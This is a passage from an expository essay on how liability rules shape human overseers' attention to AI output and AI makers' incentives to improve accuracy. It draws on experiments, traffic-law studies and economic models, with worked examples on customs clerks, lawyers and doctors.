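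Feldman and Singh asked whether the law could do this openly without distorting people's incentives. They call a party *vigilant* if it takes more care than the law requires, whether or not that care involves attention. Under *pure comparative vigilance*, the more vigilant party pays a smaller share of the loss. If the accountant spends $3 more than the standard requires and the maker spends $1 more, the accountant has provided three quarters of the extra care and so pays one quarter of the loss.

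This rule can lead both parties to spend more on care than is efficient, even though it sounds fair. When both exactly meet the standard, either can avoid its whole share of the loss by spending one cent more, so each has a reason to go above the standard. In an example, Feldman and Singh set the loss at 216 and the chance of an accident at 1/((1 + x)(1 + y)), where x and y are what the two parties spend on care. The efficient choice is for each to spend 5, but they can settle at about 6.36 each, which is 27% more. This raises the total cost of care and expected accident losses from 16 to about 16.7.

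The parties would compete in care that a court can see, so the extra care may not solve the usual problem of overseers doing too little. An accountant could win by writing longer notes and ticking more boxes without reading the return any more closely.

The simplest solution is to fix the shares that careful parties pay, so that neither gains by taking more care than the other. Feldman and Singh prove that this restores the efficient outcome, which is why any division of the remaining $4 works in the tax example. They still consider it crude, because a party that barely meets the standard pays the same share as one that far exceeds it.

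Under their preferred rule, each party's payment changes smoothly with the care it takes. Each pays a fixed share of the loss expected when both are careful, plus an adjustment for its own conduct. Suppose the maker and the accountant split that expected loss of $4 equally. An accountant who checks bears $10, which is $8 for the check and $2 of the loss. One who doesn't check bears $18, which is the same $2 plus the full $16 that the missing check adds to the expected loss. The maker bears $12 if it tests and $14 if it doesn't.

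Each party thus pays the full cost of its own lapse, and the payments still add up to the loss. Holmström's result rules this out when care is hidden. Feldman and Singh get around his result by assuming the court observes both parties' care exactly and knows how it affects the chance of an accident. Their rule could help with precautions that leave good records, such as a maker's tests, but it does much less for an overseer's attention.

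### Accidents in the laboratory

Economists have tested parts of this theory by giving people money and letting them decide how much to spend on preventing accidents. Lewis Kornhauser and Andrew Schotter ran an early experiment of this kind in 1990. According to *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013), participants under a negligence rule complied steadily for 35 rounds when the standard was at the efficient level or not too far above it. Under strict liability, participants took too much care in the early rounds and too little in the later ones.

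In theory, the two rules should produce the same care. One plausible reason they didn't in this experiment is that people know what they have to do under a negligence standard, while under strict liability they must work out the right amount of care for themselves. If so, an accountant may respond better to a clear duty to compare five specific documents than to a general threat of having to pay. However, nobody else in the experiment lost money when an accident happened, so participants had no victim to be concerned about.

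Angelova and colleagues added a real victim. In each of six sessions, 30 students at the University of Jena in Germany made decisions in two phases of five rounds. Each student started a phase with 40 units of money and faced a 5% chance of an accident in every round, which they could cut to 1% by spending one unit. An accident wiped out another student's money, which was either 30 or 50 units. Everyone chose as though they were the person causing the accident and learned only afterwards which role they had.

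With no liability, a purely selfish student would never pay for safety, and under either liability rule a selfish student would always pay. The actual averages were much closer together:

| Rule | Prediction for selfish people | Average share of rounds in which students paid for safety |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0% | 50% |
| Strict liability | 100% | 66% |
| Negligence | 100% | 70% |

Liability clearly increased care, but by 16 to 20 percentage points rather than 100. The difference between strict liability and negligence was not statistically significant. Much of the increase seems to have come from people who were otherwise less inclined to protect others. Without liability, students who described themselves as more selfish spent less on safety, and this pattern disappeared under both liability rules. Changing α may therefore have little effect on an overseer who already cares about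 patients and a large effect on a less conscientious one.

The small effect may also reflect small stakes. Under strict liability with the lower loss, spending one unit saved a student 1.2 units on average. The net gain was 0.2 units, or about three euro cents, which a student might reasonably have ignored. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how people would respond to the threat of a ruinous lawsuit.

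Where the money goes also seems to affect how much care people take, which is a problem for the rule that makes both parties pay in full and gives the surplus to the state. Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach (2020), in *Fines versus Damages*, studied 308 people in Bonn, half of whom chose how much to spend on preventing an accident that would cost another participant 300 points. If the accident happened, the person responsible paid 270 points, which went to the victim in one version and to a charity, as a fine, in another. People spent about 25% more on prevention when the victim received the money. People facing a fine still spent more than those who would pay nothing.

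None of these experiments reproduces the relationship between a maker and an overseer, because only one person in each pair could prevent the accident, so nobody could leave that work to somebody else. The negligence sessions also applied the rule as if a court could see everything the students did.

### Drivers and their insurance

Traffic is a closer comparison, because either driver could often have prevented a crash and a court rarely knows exactly where each was looking. US states have also changed their fault rules at different times, which lets researchers compare them.

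In 1968, according to Schwartz's *Contributory and Comparative Negligence* (1978), all but seven states still denied compensation to victims who were partly at fault. By the time of Shanley's *Comparative Negligence and Jury Behavior* (1985), only nine did. White's *An Empirical Test of the Comparative and Contributory Negligence Rules* (1989) compared drivers under the two systems, using rear-end collisions that had gone to court. The results suggested that drivers had a stronger incentive to take care under contributory negligence, the older and harsher rule, than under comparative negligence, where the incentive was weaker than it should have been.

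This finding counts against the idea that comparative negligence improves on contributory negligence by softening the penalty. But most drivers settle, so the cases that reach court are unusual, and the change of rule may have altered which cases people chose to fight. The finding also concerns drivers who could be hurt themselves, so it may not apply to an accountant whose client bears the loss.

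A larger body of research concerns *no-fault insurance*, under which injured drivers claim from their own insurer regardless of who caused the crash, and the law limits their right to sue. This reduces what a careless driver can expect to pay. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) studied all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. States that adopted no-fault systems usually made insurance compulsory at the same time, so the paper compared them with states that had compulsory insurance but kept ordinary liability. It estimated that limiting liability raised traffic deaths by about 6%, equivalent to 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year nationwide.

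Insurance itself appeared to have a similar effect. When compulsory insurance laws led more drivers to buy cover, deaths rose by about 2% for each percentage point fall in the share of uninsured drivers. *On the Road Again* reports that increases in states' minimum required cover between 1982 and 2006 were also associated with higher death rates. An overseer with malpractice insurance is in much the same position as these drivers.

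The traffic evidence is less certain than these figures make it look. When Cohen and Dehejia looked only at the four years around each change in the law, the no-fault effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant, but this left them with far fewer observations. Deaths didn't clearly rise in states that made insurance compulsory, perhaps because drivers who stayed uninsured became more cautious. Earlier studies of no-fault laws also had conflicting results. Elisabeth Landes found in 1982 that the laws increased deaths, but when Paul Zador and Adrian Lund repeated the analysis in 1986 with more years of data, they found the opposite. Two other studies found no significant effect.

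Even if the 6% estimate is right, it doesn't show that drivers paid less attention to the road. Cohen and Dehejia point out that people also choose whether to wear a seat belt, whether to drink before driving and how much to drive. Liability could affect these choices without making anyone quicker to notice a stopped car ahead.

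## Why attention costs more to secure as the AI improves

In the tax example, the accountant's check was worth making because at least 5% of returns went wrong without it. As the AI improves and that rate falls, an overseer who checks only when it is worthwhile will eventually stop, and will stop sooner if they bear a smaller share of the loss from errors.

### When a check stops paying

Suppose an AI tool fills in customs declarations and a clerk approves each one. Let p be the chance that the AI has made an error, q the chance that a check finds it, D the loss if nobody does, and c the cost of checking. A clerk who bears a share α of the loss and cares only about money will check if

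p · q · α · D ≥ c.

The left side is the loss the clerk can expect to avoid by checking. Say an error costs $10,000, a check finds 80% of errors, and checking takes $5 worth of time. A clerk who bears the whole loss stops checking once the AI gets fewer than 0.0625% of declarations wrong, or one in 1,600, while a clerk who bears a quarter of it stops below 0.25%, or one in 400. The share of the loss needed to keep the clerk checking doubles each time the error rate halves, and below 0.0625% no share is large enough.

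Sometimes it is better for the clerk to stop checking. When everyone's costs are counted, a check is worth making if p · q · D is at least c, which is the same condition that a fully liable clerk applies. At error rates below 0.0625%, skipping the check is *efficient inattention*, because checking costs more than it saves. Between 0.0625% and 0.25%, a clerk who bears a quarter of the loss skips checks that are worth making, which is *harmful inattention*. At an error rate of 0.1%, for example, the clerk saves $5 by skipping a check that would have prevented $8 of expected loss.

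The catch rate falls from 80% to zero in both cases, and the number of accidents rises in both, so neither measure distinguishes them. When the AI's error rate improves from 0.07% to 0.06%, a fully liable clerk stops checking, and the errors that get through rise from 1.4 to 6 per 10,000 declarations. But the total cost per declaration, including the clerk's time, falls from $6.40 to $6. A clerk with a quarter share stops checking when the error rate improves from 0.26% to 0.24%. The errors that get through then rise from 5.2 to 24 per 10,000, and the total cost rises from $10.20 to $24.

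All of this assumes that $10,000 covers the whole harm. If a court undervalues an injury, even a fully liable overseer will stop checking too early.

Overseers also have to guess the error rate. A fully liable clerk who thinks it is 0.05% when it is 0.2% will skip checks that cost $5 and would save $16. Since the clerk's liability share is already 100%, telling the clerk the true error rate would help more than trying to raise that share. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who can put more effort into each project or complete more projects. If the worker judges the AI correctly, a better AI raises total output, even though the worker spends less effort on each project. If the worker overrates the AI, they can reduce their effort so much that, over some range, a better AI lowers total output. Underrating the AI only slows the gains in output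 as it improves.

### How closely to look

Overseers also choose how much attention to pay. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, consider products such as partly self-driving cars. The AI handles a share π of situations alone and hands the rest to the user, who has to choose a level of attention m beforehand. H(m) is the expected harm when the user steps in, and c(m) is the cost of paying attention. The user's best choice satisfies

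−(1 − π)αH′(m) = c′(m).

The left side is how much a little more attention reduces the user's expected liability, and the right side is the cost of that attention. Attention rises with α and falls with π. Because α and π enter the condition only through the product α(1 − π), making the AI need help a tenth as often reduces attention exactly as much as cutting the user's liability to a tenth.

Obidzinski and Oytana also make the plausible claim that extra liability raises attention by less as the AI handles more cases, but this doesn't follow from their assumptions. If H(m) = 100(1 − m)²/2, which has the quadratic form they use as an example, and attention costs 5m²/2, the condition gives m = A/(A + 5), where A = 100(1 − π)α.

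| Share of cases the AI handles | Attention at half liability | Attention at full liability | Expected harm per case at half liability | Expected harm per case at full liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| 99% | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.35 |

Raising the user's liability from half to full adds 0.08 to attention when the AI handles half the cases, 0.17 when it handles 90%, and 0.08 when it handles 99%. At 50%, the user already watches closely and has little room to improve. At 99%, the user so rarely has to step in that liability matters little. The claim holds here only when A is below 5, which means that the AI handles more than 95% of cases if the user bears the full loss, or more than 90% if the user bears half.

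Some of the inattention in the table is efficient. As the AI goes from handling 50% of cases to 90%, a fully liable user's expected harm rises from 0.21 to 0.56, but the total of harm and the cost of attention falls from 2.27 to 1.67. Halving the user's liability raises that total by about 13% when the AI handles 90% of cases, but only 4% when it handles 99%. But if the possible harm were 100 times as large, a fully liable user's attention would still be 0.95 with the AI handling 99% of cases.

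The model probably makes oversight look easier than it is. Its AI signals when it needs help, while the customs tool gives no warning when it makes a mistake. Obidzinski and Oytana also had to leave out users who don't realise their attention is limited, since these users have no reason to try to improve it. Greater liability won't make them more attentive unless it first makes them aware of this limit.

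### Paying people to stay alert

An employer could try to make up for a weak incentive with higher pay. But Wharton Human AI Research's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, who studied this in 2025, call it the *human-AI contracting paradox*.

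Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. They assume that the employer can see whether the final work is correct but not how hard the worker checked it. Suppose the customs clerk gets a bonus for each correct declaration. Checking raises the chance of earning it by 0.8p, so the bonus has to be at least $5/(0.8p). That is $62.50 if the AI gets 10% of declarations wrong, $625 at 1% and $6,250 at 0.1%. The clerk would also earn it almost every time, mostly for the AI's work. At a 1% error rate, the employer would pay about $624 per declaration for a check that prevents $80 of expected loss.

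Yin and colleagues show that if pay depends only on accuracy, the amount needed grows without limit as p approaches zero, even under schemes that use random spot checks, reward a high overall score or compare reviewers with one another. For a simple bonus per correct answer, the required pay grows at least as fast as 1/p. For more complex schemes, they prove only a weaker lower bound, which grows with the logarithm of 1/p for a risk-neutral worker.

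These results hold only if pay can't go below zero. If the employer could fine the clerk for each error that got through, the fine would also have to be $6,250 at an error rate of 0.1%, but a clerk who checked would rarely pay it. The clerk's expected fines would be $1.25 per declaration, so pay of $6.25 would cover both the fines and the clerk's time, however reliable the AI was. Liability works like such a fine, so it is a much cheaper incentive than a bonus. But at an error rate of 0.01%, the fine would have to be $62,500. Many clerks couldn't pay that, and it is over six times the loss a court would be trying to compensate.

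Yin and colleagues propose rewarding people for catching planted errors instead. The employer makes the AI's output wrong in a few cases where the employer knows the correct answer. If it did this in 2% of declarations, a bonus of $312.50 per planted error caught would make checking worthwhile. The bonuses would cost about $5 per declaration, no matter how rarely the AI made mistakes of its own. The clerk must not be able to recognise planted errors without checking, so the employer could reuse mistakes the AI made in the past. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on survey and protein data, but they calculated the workers' effort from a formula, so the tests can't show how real people would respond.

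Planted errors can also keep the clerk checking when the checks aren't worth their cost. If the AI gets 0.01% of declarations wrong, a $5 check prevents only 80 cents of expected loss, so the employer would do better to let the clerk stop.

In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says that the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better". According to Wharton's summary of the research, a firm may rationally delay adopting the AI, accept its occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find a related effect in finance, where better AI raises the extra pay workers can earn because it makes an investment more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks.

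Wharton's summary also recommends AI that is predictably good at some tasks and bad at others. Suppose the customs tool gets 0.1% of all declarations wrong. A clerk with a quarter share expects to save $2 by checking one at random, less than the $5 a check costs. But if all the errors fall in an easily recognised 5% of declarations, such as those for chemicals, the error rate there is 2%. Checking one of those saves the clerk an expected $40, so the clerk checks them all and skips the rest, which contain no errors. This removes the harmful inattention without changing the AI's overall reliability.

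### When better AI leads to worse work

Many workers can also choose whether to use the AI at all. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides how much of a task to give to the AI and how carefully to verify the result. In the model, the benefit of delegating is proportional to how much the worker delegates, so it is almost always best to delegate the whole task or none of it. The worker does the task by hand, delegates it and checks the result, or delegates it without checking. A small change in the AI or in the worker's skill can make the worker switch suddenly from one of these options to another.

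A small improvement in the AI can lower the overall success rate. In the paper's default numbers, success is worth 14 units more to the worker than failure, and a worker doing the task by hand succeeds 75% of the time. Suppose doing it by hand takes 1.5 units of effort and the worker can't spot the AI's errors. If the AI succeeds 64% of the time, delegating would lose the worker 1.54 units on average, which is more than the effort it saves, so they do the task by hand. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, delegating loses them only 1.4 units, so they delegate everything and the success rate falls from 75% to 65%. The institution loses more than the worker gains, because success is worth 26 units to it.

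Better checking skills can have the same effect. A worker who becomes slightly better at spotting errors may start delegating while still catching too few of them to make up for the AI's lower accuracy. In this model, that happens because the worker bears too little of the loss from a failure, as the clerk with a quarter share does, and not because anyone is biased or overrates the AI. It is less certain that the shift is sudden, because workers move to the AI gradually in a version of the model where delegation becomes increasingly costly.

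Huang and colleagues also apply the model to one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays both with and without AI. The clinician took 117 seconds per case with the AI and 173 without it, and got every finding right in 39% of cases with it and 45% without. Using the model, they estimate that the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors. But the difference in accuracy is only two X-rays, so the example illustrates the method more than it tests the theory.

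One remedy in the model is to reward verification itself, which leads more workers to check, provided the employer can observe it.

### Less effort on confident predictions

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measured how people's effort changes with an AI's confidence. In the first of two online experiments, 1,501 American adults each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and earned 35 cents per correct answer plus a chance at $20 that grew with their accuracy. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often such statements were true. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when it gave even odds.

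In the second experiment, people judged some statements with the AI's estimate and some without it. With the estimate, they used outside sources for 63% of statements instead of 69%, and spent 44.6 seconds on each instead of 48.3. They saved most of this time where the AI was confident, spending seven seconds less on statements it rated more than 75% likely to be true, but only about one second less on those it rated between 25% and 75%.

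Most of this looks like efficient inattention. Accuracy was 72.3% with the AI's estimate, compared with 68.9% without it. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the reduced effort made people's own research 2.7 percentage points less likely to point to the right answer on statements the AI rated as probably false, but made little difference on other statements.

The larger problem was that people trusted their own research too much and overruled the AI when it was confident and usually right. Letting the AI decide those cases alone raised accuracy to 74.9%. By contrast, Shaw and Nave found that most people who consulted a chatbot adopted its wrong answers. The results may differ because Agarwal's participants saw a probability and could look up the facts, while Shaw and Nave's got an answer to a reasoning problem.

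GPT-4o was right about only 73% of the statements, so this experiment can't show how people behave when errors are rare. The August 2026 version of the paper estimates what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was right 86.4% of the time with web access. The best policy would send people 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and their help would raise accuracy above the AI's own by only 0.4 percentage points, down from 2.3. This assumes that people would respond to the newer model's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. If each error cost $10,000, even a 0.4-point gain would save an average of $40 per statement.

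### Lapses at any penalty

These models treat attention as a choice, but people also lose focus without choosing to. Some precautions, such as a guard rail, keep working once installed, but others have to be repeated. A radiologist, for example, has to examine each new scan carefully. The legal scholar Mark Grady's *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error* (1994) calls a failure to repeat such a precaution a *compliance error*. Even a conscientious person will make these errors if the precaution comes up often enough. An overseer who lapses on 1% of checks and makes 100 checks a day has a 63% chance of lapsing at least once on any given day.

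In *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents*, Cooter and Porat argue that a lapse isn't necessarily negligent, because reasonable people lapse from time to time. Yet negligence law holds doctors and drivers liable for the harm their lapses cause. They show that liability for reasonable lapses distorts how much care people take, and can lead them to switch between activities with different risks of lapses, even when the switch is wasteful.

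Suppose a fully liable overseer handles 20,000 cases a year, the AI gets 0.1% of them wrong, and the overseer lapses on 1%. The overseer will miss an error about once every five years, which at $10,000 per error is an expected cost of $2,000 a year. If the overseer can't lapse any less often, this liability works as a tax on doing the job. The overseer may ask for higher pay or move to work where a lapse costs less, but neither improves the checks.

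Lapses also limit how much liability can raise the catch rate. If a check finds 80% of errors and the overseer lapses on 1% of cases, the catch rate can't exceed 79.2%, however large the penalty. At that maximum, the overseer misses 20.8% of the AI's errors. About one in 21 of those misses comes from a lapse, and in the rest the overseer looked but didn't see the error.

The deployer can reduce lapses more than a penalty can. Besides cutting the caseload, it can set up the customs software to require the clerk to open the invoice before approving a declaration. Like Grady's guard rail, this works without anyone having to remember it, though the clerk still has to read the invoice.

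## How AI makers respond when users carry the liability

The customs clerk could not change the AI's error rate. Makers choose that rate, the AI's price and which customers to sell to, and these choices depend partly on who is liable for the AI's mistakes.

A maker that never has to pay damages can still profit from testing its software, because customers who bear the losses from errors will pay more for tested software. In the tax example, an accountant who bore every loss always checked and the maker never tested, but that calculation left out the software's price. An accountant who checks expects to lose $16 per return with untested software and $4 with tested software, so they would pay up to $12 more per return for the tested version. The test costs $10, so the maker runs it.

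Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, prove a general version of this result for products that can hurt someone other than the buyer, such as a lawnmower that flings a stone at a neighbour. If buyers have enough money to pay for the harm and can see how safe the product is, making them pay for all of it is efficient. Buyers then use the product carefully and pay for safety features that are worth their cost. They also buy the right amount, because the price plus their expected liability equals the product's full cost to society.

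### Buyers who can't pay

If the accountant could pay only $100 of a $400 error, checking an untested return would save them $6, less than the $8 it costs, so they wouldn't check. They would pay at most $5 more for tested software, so the maker wouldn't test. The total cost would rise from $22 to $40.

Hay and Spier propose that the user pay as much of the damages as possible and the maker pay the rest. Testing then saves the maker $15 in damages and lets it charge $5 more, so the maker tests. The accountant still doesn't check, and the total cost is $30.

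Making the manufacturer pay for harm its customers cause can drive away the harmless customers. In Hay and Spier's example, a product costs $10 to make, and the buyers have no money to pay damages. Of the buyers, 99% cause no harm and value the product at $12.99. The other 1% cause $300 of harm each and value it at $310.01. If the manufacturer has to pay for the harm, the average cost is $13, so the harmless buyers leave. The price then rises to $310, and only the harmful buyers remain. An AI maker that can't tell careful users from careless ones could have the same problem if the careful ones value the AI less, perhaps because they spend more time checking it.

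### Users who overrate the AI

Buyers can also overestimate an AI's accuracy, as Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) model in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*. For example, an AI might predict whether a patient has a disease, while the doctor decides how hard to investigate whether treatment would help. In the model, the maker has no competitors and charges as much as the doctor will pay.

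A fully liable doctor who judges the AI correctly makes the efficient effort, and the maker chooses the efficient accuracy. A doctor who overrates the AI makes too little effort, and the maker takes advantage of the mistake by charging for the accuracy the doctor perceives. If perceived accuracy rises faster than true accuracy, the doctor overpays for improvements and the maker spends too much on them. If it rises more slowly, the maker spends too little.

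Moving some of the liability to the maker can, surprisingly, make the doctor work harder. The maker now bears part of the true losses, so it has less reason to spend money on improvements that exist largely in the doctor's imagination. It makes the AI less accurate, and the doctor, who notices some of the change, has more reason to make an effort. The doctor's smaller share of the loss has the opposite effect. In the model, the incentive to make an effort is proportional to

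α(1 − q̃),

where q̃ is the accuracy the doctor perceives, so 1 − q̃ is the error rate the doctor believes in. Effort therefore increases only if the believed error rate rises by a larger factor than the one by which the doctor's share falls.

Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time, but a fully liable doctor thinks it is wrong 2% of the time. The law then moves a tenth of the loss to the maker, which lets the true error rate rise to 10.2%, and the doctor's estimate rises to 2.4%. The doctor's share of the loss times the estimated error rate goes from 1 × 2% = 2% to 0.9 × 2.4% = 2.16%, so the doctor makes slightly more effort. A small change in accuracy is enough because the doctor's initial estimate was so low.

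This is a fairly narrow basis for expecting maker liability to improve oversight. The clearest case requires perceived accuracy to rise faster than true accuracy, which can't continue as an AI approaches perfection. In the example, the doctor's estimate of the AI's accuracy can rise by only two more percentage points, while its true accuracy can rise by ten. Obidzinski and Oytana find that when perceived accuracy rises more slowly, moving liability to the maker could make the AI either more or less accurate.

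The doctor's effort goes into a separate question about the treatment, so it is also not quite vigilance. It prevents some of the harm from wrong predictions without revealing that they were wrong.

Telling doctors the AI's true error rate would help them, as it would help the customs clerk. But Obidzinski and Oytana point out that a monopolist gains nothing by correcting customers who overrate its product, though a competitor might gain from correcting them.

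### Users who don't expect to be inattentive

Users can also be wrong about themselves. In their 2024 paper on inattention, Obidzinski and Oytana give the example of a maker that can build a self-driving car with low or high autonomy. The driver has to step in 60% of the time with low autonomy, 20% of the time with high autonomy, and every time in an ordinary car. Each intervention takes 40 units of effort. Drivers are less attentive when the car does more, so the expected harm per intervention is 10 in an ordinary car, 20 with low autonomy and 30 with high autonomy. Development costs are 5 for low autonomy and 25 for high autonomy.

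The total cost to everyone is 50 with ordinary cars, 41 with low-autonomy cars and 39 with high-autonomy cars, so it would be best for everyone to have the high-autonomy car.

A quarter of the users are *naive*, meaning they ignore the harm their inattention may cause. They will pay only for the effort they save, which is worth 16 with low autonomy and 32 with high autonomy. The other users are *sophisticated* and take the harm into account.

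Obidzinski and Oytana first suppose that the maker sets a price naive users will pay, so that everyone buys. In their calculation, a maker with no liability builds the low-autonomy car because it earns 11 from that car and only 7 from the high-autonomy one. A strictly liable maker builds the high-autonomy car because it earns 1 from that car and would lose 1 on the low-autonomy one. But the strictly liable maker could earn 2 by charging 42 for the high-autonomy car and selling it only to sophisticated users. Obidzinski and Oytana conclude that maker liability may increase autonomy but exclude some users.

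This comparison leaves out a more profitable option. Under strict maker liability, sophisticated users would pay 26 for the low-autonomy car. Of that, 16 is for the effort they save and 10 is for the harm they no longer pay for. The maker expects to pay 12 in damages per buyer, and three quarters of users buy, so its profit is 0.75 × (26 − 12) − 5 = 5.5.

The maker's profit without liability also needs to be corrected, from 11 to 9. Expected harm is 0.6 × 20 = 12 with the low-autonomy car and 10 with an ordinary car, so sophisticated users who have to pay for the harm will offer only 14 for the low-autonomy car, not 16. This increase in harm violates the general model's assumption that greater autonomy reduces expected harm.

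| Car | Total cost if everyone uses it | Profit if users are liable and all buy | Profit if the maker is liable and all buy | Profit if the maker is liable and only sophisticated users buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low autonomy | 41 | 9 | −1 | 5.5 |
| High autonomy | 39 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

With these numbers, strict maker liability doesn't increase autonomy. The maker builds the low-autonomy car under either rule, but it stops selling to naive users when it is liable, and the total cost rises from 41 to 44.5. Splitting the loss doesn't help either, because no split makes selling the high-autonomy car to everyone the most profitable option.

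The intended trade-off returns once naive users make up more than about 57% of users, because selling only to sophisticated users is then no longer worthwhile. A strictly liable maker instead sells the high-autonomy car to everyone, and the total cost falls from 41 to 39. The case for maker liability in this example therefore depends heavily on how many users are unaware of their own inattention, though this does not refute the general model.

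### Accuracy that buyers can't see

Even a buyer who doesn't overestimate an AI's reliability may not know how much work its maker has put into it, since makers often keep their training data and methods secret. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, study experts who know how reliable the technology generally is but not how much a particular maker has improved it.

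If the expert is liable, they check the AI's advice whenever checking is worth the effort. But the AI's maker doesn't pay for errors and can't charge more for improvements buyers can't see, so it doesn't improve the AI. If the maker is liable, it has a reason to improve the AI, but the expert then has only their reputation to lose and may follow the AI's advice without checking.

Suppose a lawyer can settle a case or take it to trial. A trial earns the lawyer $4,000, but 30% of trials go badly, costing the client $20,000 and the lawyer $20,000 in lost reputation. An AI recommends settlement or trial, and when it hallucinates, its advice is no better than a coin toss. The lawyer can spend $200 on checking the advice, which exposes 80% of hallucinations, and settles if they find one.

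Here, the AI's reliability is the share of its answers that aren't hallucinations. Suppose a liable maker would raise reliability by about three percentage points if it expected nobody to check the answers, but by only about half a point if it expected the lawyer to check, since the lawyer would catch most of the errors the maker would otherwise pay for. The table shows the average gain per case over always settling, after everyone's costs and losses, calculated from these numbers with De Chiara and colleagues' model. The last column is for a conditional rule, under which the maker pays only if the lawyer checked.

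| Reliability before the maker's improvements | Lawyer liable | Maker liable | Maker liable only if the lawyer checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | $2,019 (lawyer checks) | $2,039 (lawyer checks) | $2,039 (lawyer checks) |
| 83% | $2,055 (lawyer checks) | $1,802 (no check) | $2,074 (lawyer checks) |
| 95% | $2,482 (lawyer checks) | $2,599 (no check) | $2,499 (lawyer checks) |

When the maker is liable, a better starting technology can make things worse. A lawyer protecting only their own reputation checks the AI's work until its reliability reaches about 83.3%. If the technology starts at 82%, the maker's small improvement leaves it below that point. If it starts at 83%, the same improvement would take it past that point, so the lawyer stops checking. The maker then raises reliability to 86%, but the chance of harming the client still rises from about 0.5% to 2.1% per case, and the average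 gain falls by $237. If the client's loss is also counted, checking would have been worthwhile until reliability reached about 96%.

This is the same harmful inattention as that of the clerk who bore only part of the loss, except that the maker makes up for some of it. At 95%, it makes up for enough that holding the maker liable gives the best result, even though nobody checks. De Chiara and colleagues prove that holding the expert liable can be better only in a range where it leads the expert to check, and that holding the maker liable is always better once the technology is good enough. They conclude that the best rule may change as AI improves.

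They also find that better checkers can lead to worse AI. If the lawyer could catch more hallucinations, the maker would pay for fewer of them and might cut its investment by more than is efficient.

A maker could also accept liability voluntarily. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers from copyright claims over material its AI generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can commit a maker to improving its product, because the maker will have to pay for the product's errors. But the promise also gives the customer less reason to look for copied material.

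### Making the maker pay unless the user was careless

The conditional rule in the table works like the rule that led both sides to take care in the tax example. It gives the best result at 83%, because the lawyer checks to pass the liability to the maker, and the maker still improves the AI a little. At 95% it does worse than full maker liability, because the maker relies on the lawyer's checks instead of making larger improvements. If the AI became so reliable that the lawyer didn't check, the lawyer would be liable and the maker would have no reason to improve it further.

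A more serious problem arises if a court can verify that the lawyer checked the AI's advice but not what the lawyer found. De Chiara and colleagues show that an expert with little reputation to lose may then check only to escape liability, and could follow the advice even after discovering that it is a hallucination.

In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) propose a broader rule called *manufacturer residual liability*. Operators and victims pay for accidents they negligently cause. If neither was negligent, the maker pays, even if nobody can prove the robot was defective. Hay and Spier's rule applies when buyers can't pay, whereas this one depends on whether operators and victims were negligent.

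This rule works even if buyers can't tell how safe a robot is. A maker of dangerous robots expects to pay more damages and has to charge more, so in a competitive market the safer robots are cheaper. But a careful operator, like Shavell's careful drivers, has no reason to limit how much they use the robot. Guerra and colleagues suggest that the maker could charge for use. For example, if each operation with a surgical robot adds $50 to the maker's expected damages, the maker could charge the hospital $50 per operation.

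*Optimal Liability Rules for Combined Human-AI Health Care Decisions* (Chopard and Musy, 2025) also finds that combining strict liability for AI makers with liability for doctors who are at fault is efficient. It identifies another efficient rule, similar to Hay and Spier's benchmark, in which only the doctor is liable. In a 2024 version, Chopard and Musy emphasise that it matters how the doctor and the maker divide the compensation, and whether one party's care makes the other's more or less useful.

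### What a court would have to observe

These rules require courts to establish very different facts about the user.

| Rule | What the court must establish about the user | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The user pays everything | That they caused the harm while using the AI | Users can pay, and can judge the AI and themselves correctly |
| The user pays what they can and the maker pays the rest | How much the user can pay | Makers don't drive away careful users by raising prices |
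| The maker pays everything | That they followed the AI's advice | Users have some other reason to check |
| The user and the maker pay fixed shares | Nothing about the user's care | Lawmakers know how users misjudge the AI and how makers will respond |
| The maker pays only if the user checked | That they checked, and sometimes what they found | Checking leaves evidence |
| The maker pays unless someone was negligent | Whether they met the required standard of care | The standard covers the precautions that matter |

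From a log, a court can realistically establish what an AI recommended and what a lawyer did next, but not how closely the lawyer read the recommendation. Obidzinski and Oytana leave user negligence out of their 2025 model for this reason. Guerra and colleagues give looking in the rear-view mirror as one example of a precaution that courts can't verify, and an overseer's glance at a gauge is very similar.

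Making the user pay for every error avoids this problem, as it did in the tax example, but it also gives makers no reason to make improvements that buyers can't see. Holmström's problem of hidden care therefore applies to both users and makers, since neither the user's attention nor the maker's work is fully visible.

A negligence standard for the maker also has problems. Obidzinski and Oytana note that a court would need to know how accurate the AI should have been, and the maker is likely to know more about this than the court. A minimum standard also can't correct a maker that spends too much on accuracy because its customers overrate the improvements.

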